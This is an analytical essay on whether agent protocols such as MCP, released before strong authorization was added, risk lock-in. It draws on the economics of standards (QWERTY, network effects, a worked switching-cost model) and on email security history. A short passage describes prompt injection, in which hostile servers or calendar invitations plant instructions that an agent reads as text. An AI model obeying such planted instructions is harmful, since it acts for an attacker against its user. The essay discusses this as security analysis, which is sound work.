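# Lock-in of agent protocols and interfaces designed before strong security was thought necessary

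## Agent protocols, their early spread and the entrenchment objection

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the messages that pass between an AI agent and the software around it. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* (2026) defines an agent as "models using tools in a loop", a definition it takes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In such a loop, a short program keeps calling a language model, which has tools that let it search the web, send a message or change a file. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data. MCP has since become the most widely used protocol of its kind. Other protocols serve related purposes. For example, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), released in 2025, lets agents describe themselves and pass tasks to each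 other.

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to reach a calendar, a code repository and a customer database often had to write a separate connection for each, and the developer of a second assistant had to write them all again. A shared format removes that duplication, but everyone who adopts it also inherits any weakness it has. Anthropic published MCP without an authorization framework, when agents were still clumsy and little seemed to be at stake. The question is whether the conventions of that period have become hard to change now that agents are more capable.

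### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Am I free on Thursday afternoon?" According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), a model without tools suggests a list of steps, beginning with something like "open the calendar", which the user carries out by hand. With MCP, the assistant can check the calendar itself.

Three pieces of software take part. The host is the AI application that the user has open, such as Claude Desktop. The server is the program that offers tools or data, in this case the calendar. The client is a connector inside the host, and the host creates one for each server. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol walks through the exchange with a weather tool; with a calendar it would go like this:

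1. The client sends the server a request for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema of the inputs it accepts.
3. The host merges the tools of all connected servers into one registry and gives the model access to it, together with the user's question.
4. The model picks a tool and writes out a call, which consists of the tool's name and the arguments, here Thursday's date.
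5. The host intercepts the call and works out which server it belongs to, and the client sends it there.
6. The server looks up the appointments and returns them. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and answers the user.

Until July 2026, the client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and declared which features they supported. In the current version, each request carries this information.

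The model uses the calendar only by reading and writing text. Tool descriptions and results are text written by others, and they enter the same context as the user's own words. A hostile server can therefore put instructions where the model will read them, and so can a stranger who sends a calendar invitation containing a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Gradient Flow's *Tired of Custom AI Wiring?* relays a warning from Jason Martin of the security firm HiddenLayer that ordinary input filters may miss instructions planted in tool descriptions, because they arrive through the protocol rather than the user interface.

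Where a server runs strongly affects whether it needs to check who is calling. The host starts a local server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's input and output, a channel known as the stdio transport. A remote server runs on someone else's computers, communicates over the web and typically serves many clients at once. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now looks after MCP, the original design was for a single AI application and a local process. In that setting the question of who is calling hardly arises, because the user has started both programs, but it arises with every request to a server on the open web.

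Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Web applications commonly handle access to a user's account through OAuth, a family of standards that lets the user grant an application limited access without giving it a password. For example, an assistant that needs access to a user's calendar sends the user to the calendar provider's login page. The user signs in and agrees to let the assistant read appointments but not edit them. The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that represents this permission, and the assistant attaches it to its requests. Someone who steals the token can do only what it allows, and the provider can cancel it without changing the user's password.

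The first specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from 2024, left consent, security policy and "user authorization decisions" to the host. OAuth was added as an optional feature in March 2025 (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*), when developers had already been writing servers for four months. MCP's documentation now recommends OAuth for remote servers.

### How far MCP has spread

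Also in March 2025, OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began to support MCP across its products. By the end of that year, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code had adopted it too. Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that most developers use to implement a protocol.

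Growth has not slowed since. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about fifteen months after launch, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. In July 2026 the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) said the four main SDKs had "close to half-a-billion downloads a month". Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a slightly lower figure of over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year.

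Download counts don't show how many users or servers there are. Automated systems that build and test software may download a package again on every run, so one company can generate thousands of downloads, while a server with a million users may need only one copy. The figures are also hard to compare. The December total covers SDKs in two programming languages, and the July total covers four. "Active public" servers and "potential" servers are different categories, so the increase from 10,000 to 70,000 doesn't show sevenfold growth in two months. The closest figure to a user count is Anthropic's statement that millions of people use the roughly 950 servers in Claude's directory every day, but that covers only one company's products.

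Still, the figures all suggest that MCP has spread widely, and who has adopted it may matter more than any of them. A change to MCP now has to reach competing AI companies, the cloud providers that host servers for their customers, and a very large number of developers whom none of these companies control.

### The case for releasing agents while they are weak

A month before MCP, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let Claude operate a computer as a person does, by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* dates the release to October 22, 2024. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for the next-best model of the same type and 70 to 75 percent for people. During one recorded demonstration, Claude stopped the recording by clicking the wrong thing, and the footage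 was lost.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains why the company released the model anyway. Anthropic grades its models by the safeguards they need, and it placed this one at level 2, below the levels for models that present catastrophic risks. It expected later models to reach those levels and thought that computer use might then make the risks worse, so it judged it better to introduce the capability early and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high". The same post warned of prompt injection, so Anthropic knew of at least one such issue when it released the model.

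OpenAI had made a broader version of the argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because people and institutions need time to adjust and to put regulation in place. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fuller reasoning. If powerful AI arrives in one jump, developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their capabilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did when it at first held back its early language model GPT-2. If it arrives through a series of steps, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and then "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied this reasoning to agents when the company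 released ChatGPT agent. He told users to give it only the minimum access it needed and defended the release as a way of "learning from contact with reality", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. He objected that the alignment post pushed the company toward releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). His objection was about the burden of proof for models, not the interfaces that models use.

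Both companies assumed that agents would get stronger, and they have. One indirect measure is how much work agents now do on systems that used to serve people. This measures reliance on agents rather than their skill, but reliance is arguably more relevant to a question about protocols. At Honeycomb, whose software lets engineers query the behavior of their own systems, agents now make nearly 20 percent of all monthly interactive queries, its director of AI strategy says in the July 2026 release announcement. In the same announcement, an executive at the database company Supabase looks forward to tools that will ask for confirmation before a query deletes data, a precaution that makes sense only if agents are able to delete it.

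The argument for early release has a gap, because a company can't withdraw a protocol that others have built on as easily as it can withdraw a feature of its own model. Anthropic presented computer use as a reversal of earlier practice. Developers had previously made tools to fit the model, and now the model could use the screens and buttons that already existed. No outside company had to build anything, so Anthropic could change or withdraw the feature alone. With MCP, whoever wants an agent to use a calendar has to write a server in MCP's format, and Anthropic can't recall servers that belong to other people.

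Neither company's statement addresses this. OpenAI comes closest when it writes in its post that its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, has revision built in "to avoid ossifying". That precaution is sensible for a document with one owner, but it doesn't carry over to a standard that thousands of organizations have built on.

### The entrenchment objection

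The entrenchment objection starts from that gap. Laid out as a chain, it runs:

1. A company releases an interface while agents are weak, and leaves out protections that seem unnecessary for agents of that strength.
2. Developers adopt the interface widely, because it is simple and useful.
3. Products, habits and further software come to depend on its conventions, including the weak ones.
4. Changing a convention then takes many parties acting together, and those who move first bear costs while gaining little.
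5. Stronger agents arrive and use the same conventions, so a flaw that once exposed a clumsy assistant exposes a capable one with access to much more.

If every link holds, the early release did not buy safety cheaply. It deferred the cost until the worst time to pay it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to agent protocols early, in a short passage on lock-in. The paper was first posted in January 2025, two months after MCP's release. It warns that widespread adoption of "insufficiently secure or otherwise harmful infrastructure could be difficult to reverse". A party that abandons a common protocol loses the traffic that runs over it, and benefits from leaving only once enough others have left too. The paper's precedent is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. The protocol has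 no means of checking whether a claimed route is real, and networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version. Chan and colleagues ask for procedures to update agent infrastructure effectively, but don't conclude that developers should wait.

Bucknall and colleagues gave the fullest statement of this argument in October 2026. They argue that protocols which neglect security early on build up a "security deficit" that becomes harder to clear as adoption rises, for both practical and economic reasons. The practical difficulties include adding security without interrupting service and staying compatible with older software that may itself give attackers a way in. The economic difficulties include collective action problems and resistance to higher prices. People used to the price of an insecure product resist paying more for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had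 it been the only one on offer. Bucknall and colleagues allow that MCP may already have reached the stage at which coordination slows security down. However, they say they have not shown that MCP has a security deficit, and claim only that the conditions for one are present.

Looser versions are common. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) extends the worry to physical machines, which owners cannot replace every two years like a phone, and warns that proprietary protocols could lock in architectural constraints if they dominate too early. Gradient Flow writes that "early releases lock in design flaws" but offers little evidence. Harvard Library Innovation Lab gives a reason to care about protocols even if changing them later turns out to be only moderately difficult. An agent is a technique that anyone with a model and a short program can reproduce, so agents are hard to regulate,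 and the protocols that give them their tools matter more as a result.

Serious researchers, mostly in AI governance, have made this objection, but they have argued mainly for its middle steps: adoption, dependence and the difficulty of change. The passage in Chan and colleagues is about network effects and does not depend on agents becoming stronger. Bucknall and colleagues do discuss changes in the models. Developers update the models behind agents every few months, so the possible attacks on a protocol keep shifting, but an update can also bring a model that is better at ignoring planted instructions. A weak protocol used with a more resistant model might be safer than it was in 2024, so the final step of the objection needs separate evidence.

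A protocol can also be costly to change without being locked in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk in general, separates path dependence, in which earlier choices constrain later ones, from lock-in, in which a choice becomes difficult to reverse. Every standard with users shows path dependence. MCP would be locked in only if its users were stuck with a convention when another would serve them better, because switching costs too much or nobody can coordinate the move.

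### The reply from learning

Defenders of early release can answer that use reveals faults, and that a fault found early is easy to fix because few systems contain it. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* made an early form of this argument, crediting two years of outside access to the company's models with insights "we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". On this view, a protocol held back until it was secure would have been secure only against the problems its designers could imagine.

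There is a stronger version of this argument, based on a history that Bucknall and colleagues themselves recount. In the 1980s, the main rival to TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs, was a suite called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). International standards bodies, backed by the European Community, IBM and other large organizations, set out to specify OSI completely before anyone had implemented it. Reconciling so many interests made the specifications enormously complex, and implementers struggled to produce systems that worked together. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. OSI then all but disappeared as a deployed suite. An agent protocol designed in full before release could have failed in the same way, and developers would presumably have settled on another protocol, which might have been no safer.

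MCP's own record gives the reply some support, because heavy use has not stopped its maintainers from making breaking changes to the written standard. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake and the sessions that had tied a client to a server, even though the maintainers admitted that developers would have to do some migration work. That version came out twenty months after launch, when downloads were near half a billion a month.

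The maintainers say removing sessions was one of the changes developers had requested most, and the developers wanted it for reliability and scale. Implementers notice quickly when a protocol makes their servers hard to run, but they have less reason to notice a missing security check if somebody else suffers the consequences. The same release also tightened authorization, so the feedback was not all about convenience, but there is no reason to expect use to reveal security faults as fast as it reveals operational ones.

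A second difficulty comes from OpenAI's own post, which calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". Some faults may appear only when an agent has enough access to be worth attacking. Years of experience with weak agents would not expose these faults, and they would surface after the protocols had been adopted, as the objection describes.

Both sides accept that repairs get harder as adoption grows, but they disagree about whether the learning came soon enough. For MCP, the period of easy repair was short, since OpenAI adopted the protocol in the same month that the first OAuth rules arrived. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP*, drawing on reporting by VentureBeat, argues that security mechanisms came only after companies had built MCP deep into their production systems, and it cites a scan that found 1,862 servers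 with no authentication. A handful of maintainers can publish a corrected specification, but it protects nobody until the people who run the servers and hosts install it. The learning reply implies that deployed systems should follow the written standard without much delay, while the objection implies that a large share of servers will stay as they were even as the standard improves.

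## Why a widely used standard can be hard to change

The benefit of installing a corrected standard depends partly on what everyone else has installed. A server or client that supports only the new version can't communicate with those that support only the old one. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s, using typewriters, telephones and computers as examples, and the entrenchment objection's idea of lock-in comes from their work. Their theory explains why a weak convention might persist, and the dispute that followed shows how easily people mistake ordinary persistence for lock-in.

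### How the keyboard got stuck

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still spells QWERTY. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a typewriter whose metal type bars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to make jams less frequent, and around 1870 he arrived at something close to QWERTY. The manufacturer Remington finished the layout in 1873. It was not yet entrenched at the start of the 1880s, when David estimates there were not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. During that decade, rival typewriters appeared that had no type bars to jam. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

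Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and was, from the beginning, a technique for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. David names three features that locked in the layout. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter is worth more to a firm if typists already know its keys, and training is worth more to a typist if firms own matching machines. The second is economies of scale, because the whole system became cheaper to use as its share grew. The third is that the investment in training was nearly irreversible, since retraining a typist on another layout was expensive. New mechanisms had made it cheap for manufacturers to change their keyboards, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

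Agent protocols share the first two features. A server is useful only to hosts that support its protocol, and SDKs, tutorials and hosting services improve as more people use that protocol. The third feature is probably weaker, because servers don't need retraining and a single SDK update can supply new code to thousands of developers. But someone still has to install the update, and an abandoned server has no one to do it.

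Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the argument a general form. Two technologies compete, and each improves as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time and are of two types, each naturally preferring a different technology. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the next arrival is equally likely to be of either type. At first, people follow their own preferences. Eventually, chance brings enough extra adopters of one type to put their preferred technology so far ahead that the benefit of joining the larger group outweighs the other type's preference. Every later adopter then chooses the leading technology. Arthur concludes that the winner is not necessarily the better technology, that nobody can predict it from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies won't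 easily dislodge it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a related predicament for governments, known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

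The typewriter is a good example of a standard that became hard to change. A different layout would have been easy to adopt in 1880, but David (2000) writes in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that Remington's engineers "did not dream of the possibility of touch-typing manuals". He stresses that such pioneers usually acted deliberately and sensibly, but without thinking about the larger system that others would build around their work. He advises governments to keep options open for longer than the market would, and to use the time to learn more before an early decision sets a precedent. He grants that waiting has a drawback, because people go without the technology in the meantime. The failure of the OSI protocols suggests an even greater risk, that a standard delayed until its design is complete may lose its chance of being adopted.

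MCP matches only part of Collingridge's dilemma. Anthropic warned about prompt injection a month before it released the protocol, and OAuth was already more than a decade old, so ignorance of the flaws can't be the whole explanation. But in 2024 nobody could know how far MCP would spread, or how much authority people would give to the agents that used it.

### Network effects and expectations

The models of David and Arthur both depend on a good becoming more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Economists call this a network effect or network externality. Katz and Shapiro (1985) distinguish several sources in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. A telephone is directly more useful when more people can be called. A computer benefits indirectly, because a popular model attracts more software. A common make of car is easier to get repaired. For MCP, the indirect effect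 matters most. Someone using Claude gains nothing immediately when another company's assistant adopts the protocol, but more hosts give developers more reason to write servers, and those servers also work with Claude.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*yᵉ*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, *yᵉ* is the number of users the buyer expects in its network, and *v* is the value of belonging to a network of that size. Each additional user adds value, but less than the one before. Buyers have to choose before they know how large the networks will be, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. The same technologies and costs can therefore lead to different outcomes. When all the products work together, the model has one equilibrium,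 because there is only one network to join.

This may be part of why OpenAI's decision to support MCP in March 2025 mattered. The decision brought OpenAI's users to the protocol and gave every developer a reason to expect that others would choose it too.

Katz and Shapiro also find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where society would gain from it. *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of this literature, describes competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and sensitive to chance. The market then "tips" to one network, after which newcomers find it hard to enter. Farrell and Klemperer favor public policies that promote compatibility. With MCP, the large companies chose compatibility voluntarily. This removes the obstacle of a dominant firm guarding a private network, but it is still difficult to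 get everyone on the shared network to move.

### The cost of going first

Railway track gauge is an example of a standard that was hard to change. According to the economic history encyclopedia entry *path dependence*, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. Existing lines were reluctant to convert unless their neighbors did too, so changing gauge meant coordinating with other railways as well as paying to move the rails.

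*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) analyzes why standards in general can be hard to replace. When many people already use an old standard and can move to a new one only gradually, the early movers bear most of the temporary disadvantages of being incompatible with everyone else. This can lead to "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard although they would be better off if they all changed.

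Suppose 100 operators use an old protocol that gives each of them a benefit of 2 + 0.1*n*, where *n* is the number of operators using it. A new protocol, which is incompatible with the old one, gives each of its *n* users a benefit of 6 + 0.1*n*. Switching subtracts 3 from an operator's benefit.

Each operator gets 2 + 10 = 12 if everyone stays and 6 + 10 − 3 = 13 if everyone moves, so all 100 would gain by moving together. But an operator who moves alone is the new standard's only user and gets 6 + 0.1 − 3 = 3.1, which is 8.9 less than by staying.

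Suppose that *k* others have already moved. An operator who stays is one of 100 − *k* on the old protocol and gets 12 − 0.1*k*. An operator who switches becomes one of *k* + 1 on the new protocol and gets 3.1 + 0.1*k*. Switching is better for the operator only when *k* is above 44.5, which means at least 45 others must have moved. The remaining operators then switch on their own, but nobody has an individual reason to be among the first 45.

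Changing the cost of switching shifts these numbers:

| Cost of switching | Benefit if all stay | Benefit to a lone switcher | Benefit if all switch | Others who must move first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6.1 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.1 | 13 | 45 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.1 | 11 | 55 |

Even if switching is free, 30 operators have to switch before the next one benefits from joining them. A good SDK can remove almost all the work of upgrading, but it can't by itself ensure that the first operator to upgrade has others to communicate with.

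This result doesn't depend on the benefit growing in a straight line. If additional users matter less and less, as Katz and Shapiro assume, 0.1*n* can be replaced with the square root of *n*, which also equals 10 when *n* is 100. With a switching cost of 3, the threshold falls only from 45 to 43. The example is also artificial in treating all operators as equals. If a single company ran 45 of the 100, it could move them together. Its benefit per operator would fall from 12 to 7.5 at first, but the others would then have reason to follow, and everyone would end at 13. MCP's use is concentrated in a few popular hosts, so a handful of companies may be able to coordinate a switch that thousands of independent developers could not.

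The last row of the table shows the opposite danger. With a switching cost of 5, the operators are better off staying where they are. But if 55 of them move, the rest will follow because the old network has become too small to be worth much, and everyone ends at 11 instead of 12. Farrell and Saloner call this tendency "excess momentum", and it arises because a new standard strands the users of the old one. Katz and Shapiro (1992), in *Product Introduction with Network Externalities*, also give conditions under which a market moves too quickly to new, incompatible technology. We therefore can't conclude from network effects alone that a standard will change too slowly. That depends on the switching costs, what people expect and who can move first.

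### Supporting both versions

Operators usually solve this problem by supporting both versions for a time. An operator that runs both the old and the new protocol can still reach the other 99, so they don't all have to switch at once. Email and the web both went through such a period when they gained encryption.

In the example, the effect depends on where the new protocol's extra 4 units of benefit come from. Suppose they come from convenience, such as servers that are easier to run, and operators get them immediately. Then the first operator to support both versions gets 6 + 10 − 3 = 13, minus the cost of maintaining two versions. If that cost is below 1, moving first is worthwhile and there is no longer a coordination problem.

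Now suppose that the 4 units are security. An operator who still accepts the old protocol gains none of it, because an attacker can use the old protocol too. The operator gets 2 + 10 − 3 = 9, which is worse than doing nothing. The simplest example is a server that checks the tokens sent by users of the new version but also serves clients that send none. An attacker can avoid the check by leaving the token out.

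A downgrade attack is a subtler version of this. Two programs that support both the old and new versions first have to agree on which one to use. If an attacker can alter the messages they exchange to do so, the attacker can remove the new version from the list of options. Each program then falls back to the old version because the other appears not to support the new one, and the connection is no safer than it was before both programs were updated.

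The new version improves security only when operators refuse the old one. An operator who already supports both versions gains 4 by refusing the old one, but loses 0.1 for each other operator who can use only that version. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only when fewer than 40 such operators remain. This assumes that the operator would bear all the harm from an attack. If nine-tenths of the harm falls on users instead, the operator gains only 0.4, and refusing is worthwhile only when fewer than four remain. Operators can therefore keep the insecure version enabled on their servers for a long time to serve a small group of old clients.

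One remedy is to put security and convenience into the same release. MCP's breaking revision of July 2026 combined tighter authorization with reliability changes that developers wanted, though its maintainers may have had other reasons for doing so. Operators who install it for reliability also get the code for the security checks, but they can still run the old version alongside it.

### Does persistence prove harm?

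The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have spent much of their careers disputing this literature, beginning with its best-known case, the QWERTY keyboard. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost of their training within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed records of typing experiments and other evidence and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. If they are right, QWERTY's survival is not an example of harmful lock-in.

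Laboratory evidence also casts doubt on lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 article by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who ran experimental markets and found none that stayed with the inferior product. They concluded that the danger of getting stuck with one is much smaller in actual markets than economists' models had suggested. However, a laboratory market is presumably much smaller than the network around a protocol, and it doesn't include servers that no one maintains anymore.

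In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis make the more general criticism that economists use the term "path dependence" for three very different claims. The weakest is that an early choice constrains later ones. This may do no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life and loses nothing. A stronger claim is that the choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time, so people may regret the choice even though it wasn't a mistake. The strongest claim is that people took or kept the worse option although they knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only this last claim a challenge to standard economics, and they think it gets much of its plausibility from evidence for the other two.

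In the worked example, all 100 operators stay on the old protocol whether the switching cost is 3 or 5. Staying is worse for them than a joint move when the cost is 3, but better when it is 5. An outsider who sees only that the old protocol has survived can't tell which case it is. Liebowitz and Margolis would also count the cost of organizing the move. At a switching cost of 3, each operator gains only 1 from a joint move, so Liebowitz and Margolis would call staying efficient if organizing the move cost more than 100 in total.

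They also think markets find ways out of lock-in. The owner of a better technology can subsidize the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. An early lead is also less secure than the models suggest. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, went on sale there in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months.

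Neither remedy applies very well to MCP. MCP is an open standard, so no owner can subsidize early adopters and recover the money from later ones, though a company with a popular host might accept some losses to protect its reputation. VHS won because buyers could see how many hours a tape held, but people choosing an MCP server can't see whether it checks tokens.

MCP's weaknesses also differ in whether a better alternative was known at the time. MCP launched without an authorization framework although OAuth already existed, so MCP's designers knew of a better alternative, at least for remote servers. It is less clear whether including it was feasible, since a more complex first version might have attracted fewer developers. Anthropic also knew about prompt injection, but nobody had a reliable fix that could have been written into the protocol. Calling either weakness lock-in requires showing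 that a better convention is available and that switching costs or poor coordination prevent its adoption.

In his reply of 2000, David explains that he and Arthur call a system locked in when it has settled into a stable state that it won't leave without an outside shock. That state may be good, bad or no different from the alternatives. David argues that Liebowitz and Margolis define harmful lock-in so narrowly that it could hardly exist, because if everyone would gain from a move after paying all the costs of arranging it, including compensation for the losers, rational people would already have moved.

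David then objects to how Liebowitz and Margolis treat the costs of escape. A society that keeps a poor standard because leaving is too expensive may be choosing correctly today, but it might never have faced that expense if it had chosen better at the start. This matters for the entrenchment objection, which is as much about whether early release was wise as about whether anyone should switch now. Operators facing a switching cost of 5 have no problem by Liebowitz and Margolis's test, but by David's, someone should still ask why they weren't given the better protocol at the start, when there was no switching cost.

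David also explains why grossly bad outcomes are rare even if lock-in is common. People notice problems and respond by writing fixes, setting up emergency teams and retraining staff, within the limits of the existing system. Programmers who prepared for the year 2000 had to repair the date formats that earlier programmers had chosen, although a different format might have been trivial to correct. David suggests that part of the spending on these repairs, which looked like productive investment, was the deferred cost of hasty decisions. Similarly, a protocol surrounded by scanners and filters might work tolerably well and still be expensive, even though the expense would not show up as a breach.

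David also points out that a standard that eventually changes may still have been locked in for years beforehand. His example is American telephone regulation. The arrival of microwave transmission in the 1950s began to undermine it, and it ended with the breakup of AT&T. One breaking revision of MCP shows that its maintainers can change the text of the standard, but not that they could have changed it sooner or that anyone else has adopted the change.

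David seems right that an explanation of lock-in should include switching costs, and Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a standard's survival alone establishes very little. Anyone who claims that a standard is locked in should be able to name a better one and show what keeps people from adopting it.

### Four tests for lock-in

In the typewriter's history, manufacturers could change the keys cheaply and typists could not. A protocol likewise has layers that differ in how hard they are to change, and each needs its own check:

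1. **Can the specification drop a bad convention?** A few maintainers control the text, so this should be the easiest change to make. If even they keep a convention that they consider harmful, for fear of breaking existing software, that is strong evidence of lock-in.
2. **Do the SDKs follow?** A rule that the SDKs ignore has little effect. What an SDK does by default matters more than what it makes possible.
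3. **Does deployed software follow?** Servers and hosts have to install the new code and then stop accepting the old path. This is where Farrell and Saloner's theory predicts the longest delay, and where any gain in security finally takes effect.
4. **Where software doesn't follow, is compatibility the stated reason?** Maintainers or operators who write that they are keeping an old feature because clients still need it are describing lock-in's mechanism directly. Such statements aren't conclusive, since compatibility is also a respectable excuse for not doing the work, and most operators never give a reason at all.

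A standard could pass the first two tests and fail the third. The fourth test is included because three causes other than lock-in can produce the same delay.

A server may stay insecure through neglect, because the person who set it up has forgotten about it or doesn't care. In these cases, the operator can fix the problem without anyone else acting. For example, an operator may be able to require a login tomorrow without losing a single client, but hasn't done so. Neglect by client owners can still cause lock-in for operators. If a tenth of clients never update, even a careful operator who wants to serve them has to keep supporting the old way of connecting.

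A convention may also persist because its maintainers think it is right. The designers of a local transport, for example, might see no point in a login between two programs that the same user has started. Critics may disagree, but if the maintainers would make the same decision today, the installed base isn't the reason for it. If the designers of a new protocol, with no existing users to protect, adopt the same convention, then compatibility probably isn't what keeps it in the older one.

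The remaining explanation is that too little time has passed. MCP is not yet two years old, and its latest revision is about ten weeks old. QWERTY took roughly two decades to go from Remington's workshop to industry standard. Many operators update on a schedule, so a survey taken soon after a release will find most of them on the old version even if nothing is keeping them there. Repeated counts of outdated servers can distinguish delay from lock-in, though a single count can't. The share of old software should keep falling if operators are merely slow, but level off with a substantial number still on the old version if they are locked in.

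## How earlier internet protocols gained security after adoption

Email, internet routing and the web were all widely used before they had much protection against forgery or eavesdropping, and each gained some later. Their histories give a rough idea of how long operators take to adopt a corrected standard and what persuades them to.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's technical standards, and the Internet Architecture Board advises it on long-term design. The board has published three analyses of how protocols succeed and change. The earliest, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), compared protocols that spread widely with rivals that did not. It found that security and good design had little to do with early success. Meeting a real need and benefiting the first users before everyone else had joined mattered more. Attackers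 often ignore a protocol until enough people use it to make an attack worthwhile, so a flaw does early adopters little harm. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, at first had no way to keep a credit card number confidential, and version 1.0 sent passwords as readable text.

This fits the first two steps of the entrenchment objection, but Thaler and Aboba are less worried about the later ones. They think a flawed protocol can still flourish if it is extensible enough for a later revision to fix it. They consider flaws more dangerous in a rigid protocol, and give the example of early online games that failed because their makers couldn't keep out cheats. The three histories below show how long a fix can take to reach the people who need it.

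### Email and the forged sender

SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, dates from 1982. Its designers assumed that a sending server would accurately report who had written a message. An email has two sender addresses, one that the servers exchange (the "envelope") and one that the reader sees. SMTP checks neither, so anyone can send a message that appears to come from a bank.

*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes the three mechanisms that engineers added to email. With SPF, first published in 2006, the owner of a domain such as bank.example lists the servers that may send its mail, but receivers check the list only against the envelope address. DKIM (2007) adds a digital signature, but a receiver that finds no signature can't tell a forgery from mail from an organization that doesn't sign. DMARC, whose specification appeared in 2015, connects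 the two checks to the sender address that the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner publish a policy for mail that fails: do nothing, treat it as spam or reject it.

Older software also limited the design of email security fixes such as the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which lets domain owners list the servers allowed to send their email. Owners publish these lists in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Thomson and Pauly (2021) write in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* that, because of outdated DNS software, a new type of record needed years of coordination before anyone could rely on it. SPF's designers put the lists in a general-purpose text record instead.

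Fewer than 5 percent of domains had DMARC before 2019, according to measurements cited by Länge and colleagues. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require a DMARC record from anyone sending them 5,000 or more messages a day. The rule took effect in February 2024 at Yahoo and in June at Google, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Valid records rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 858,782 in 2025 and 937,931 in 2026, according to counts republished by DMARC Report (2026), a blog with a commercial interest in the subject. Among the 100,000 most popular domains, Länge and colleagues found a record on 55.6 percent in April 2025 and 58.4 percent that December.

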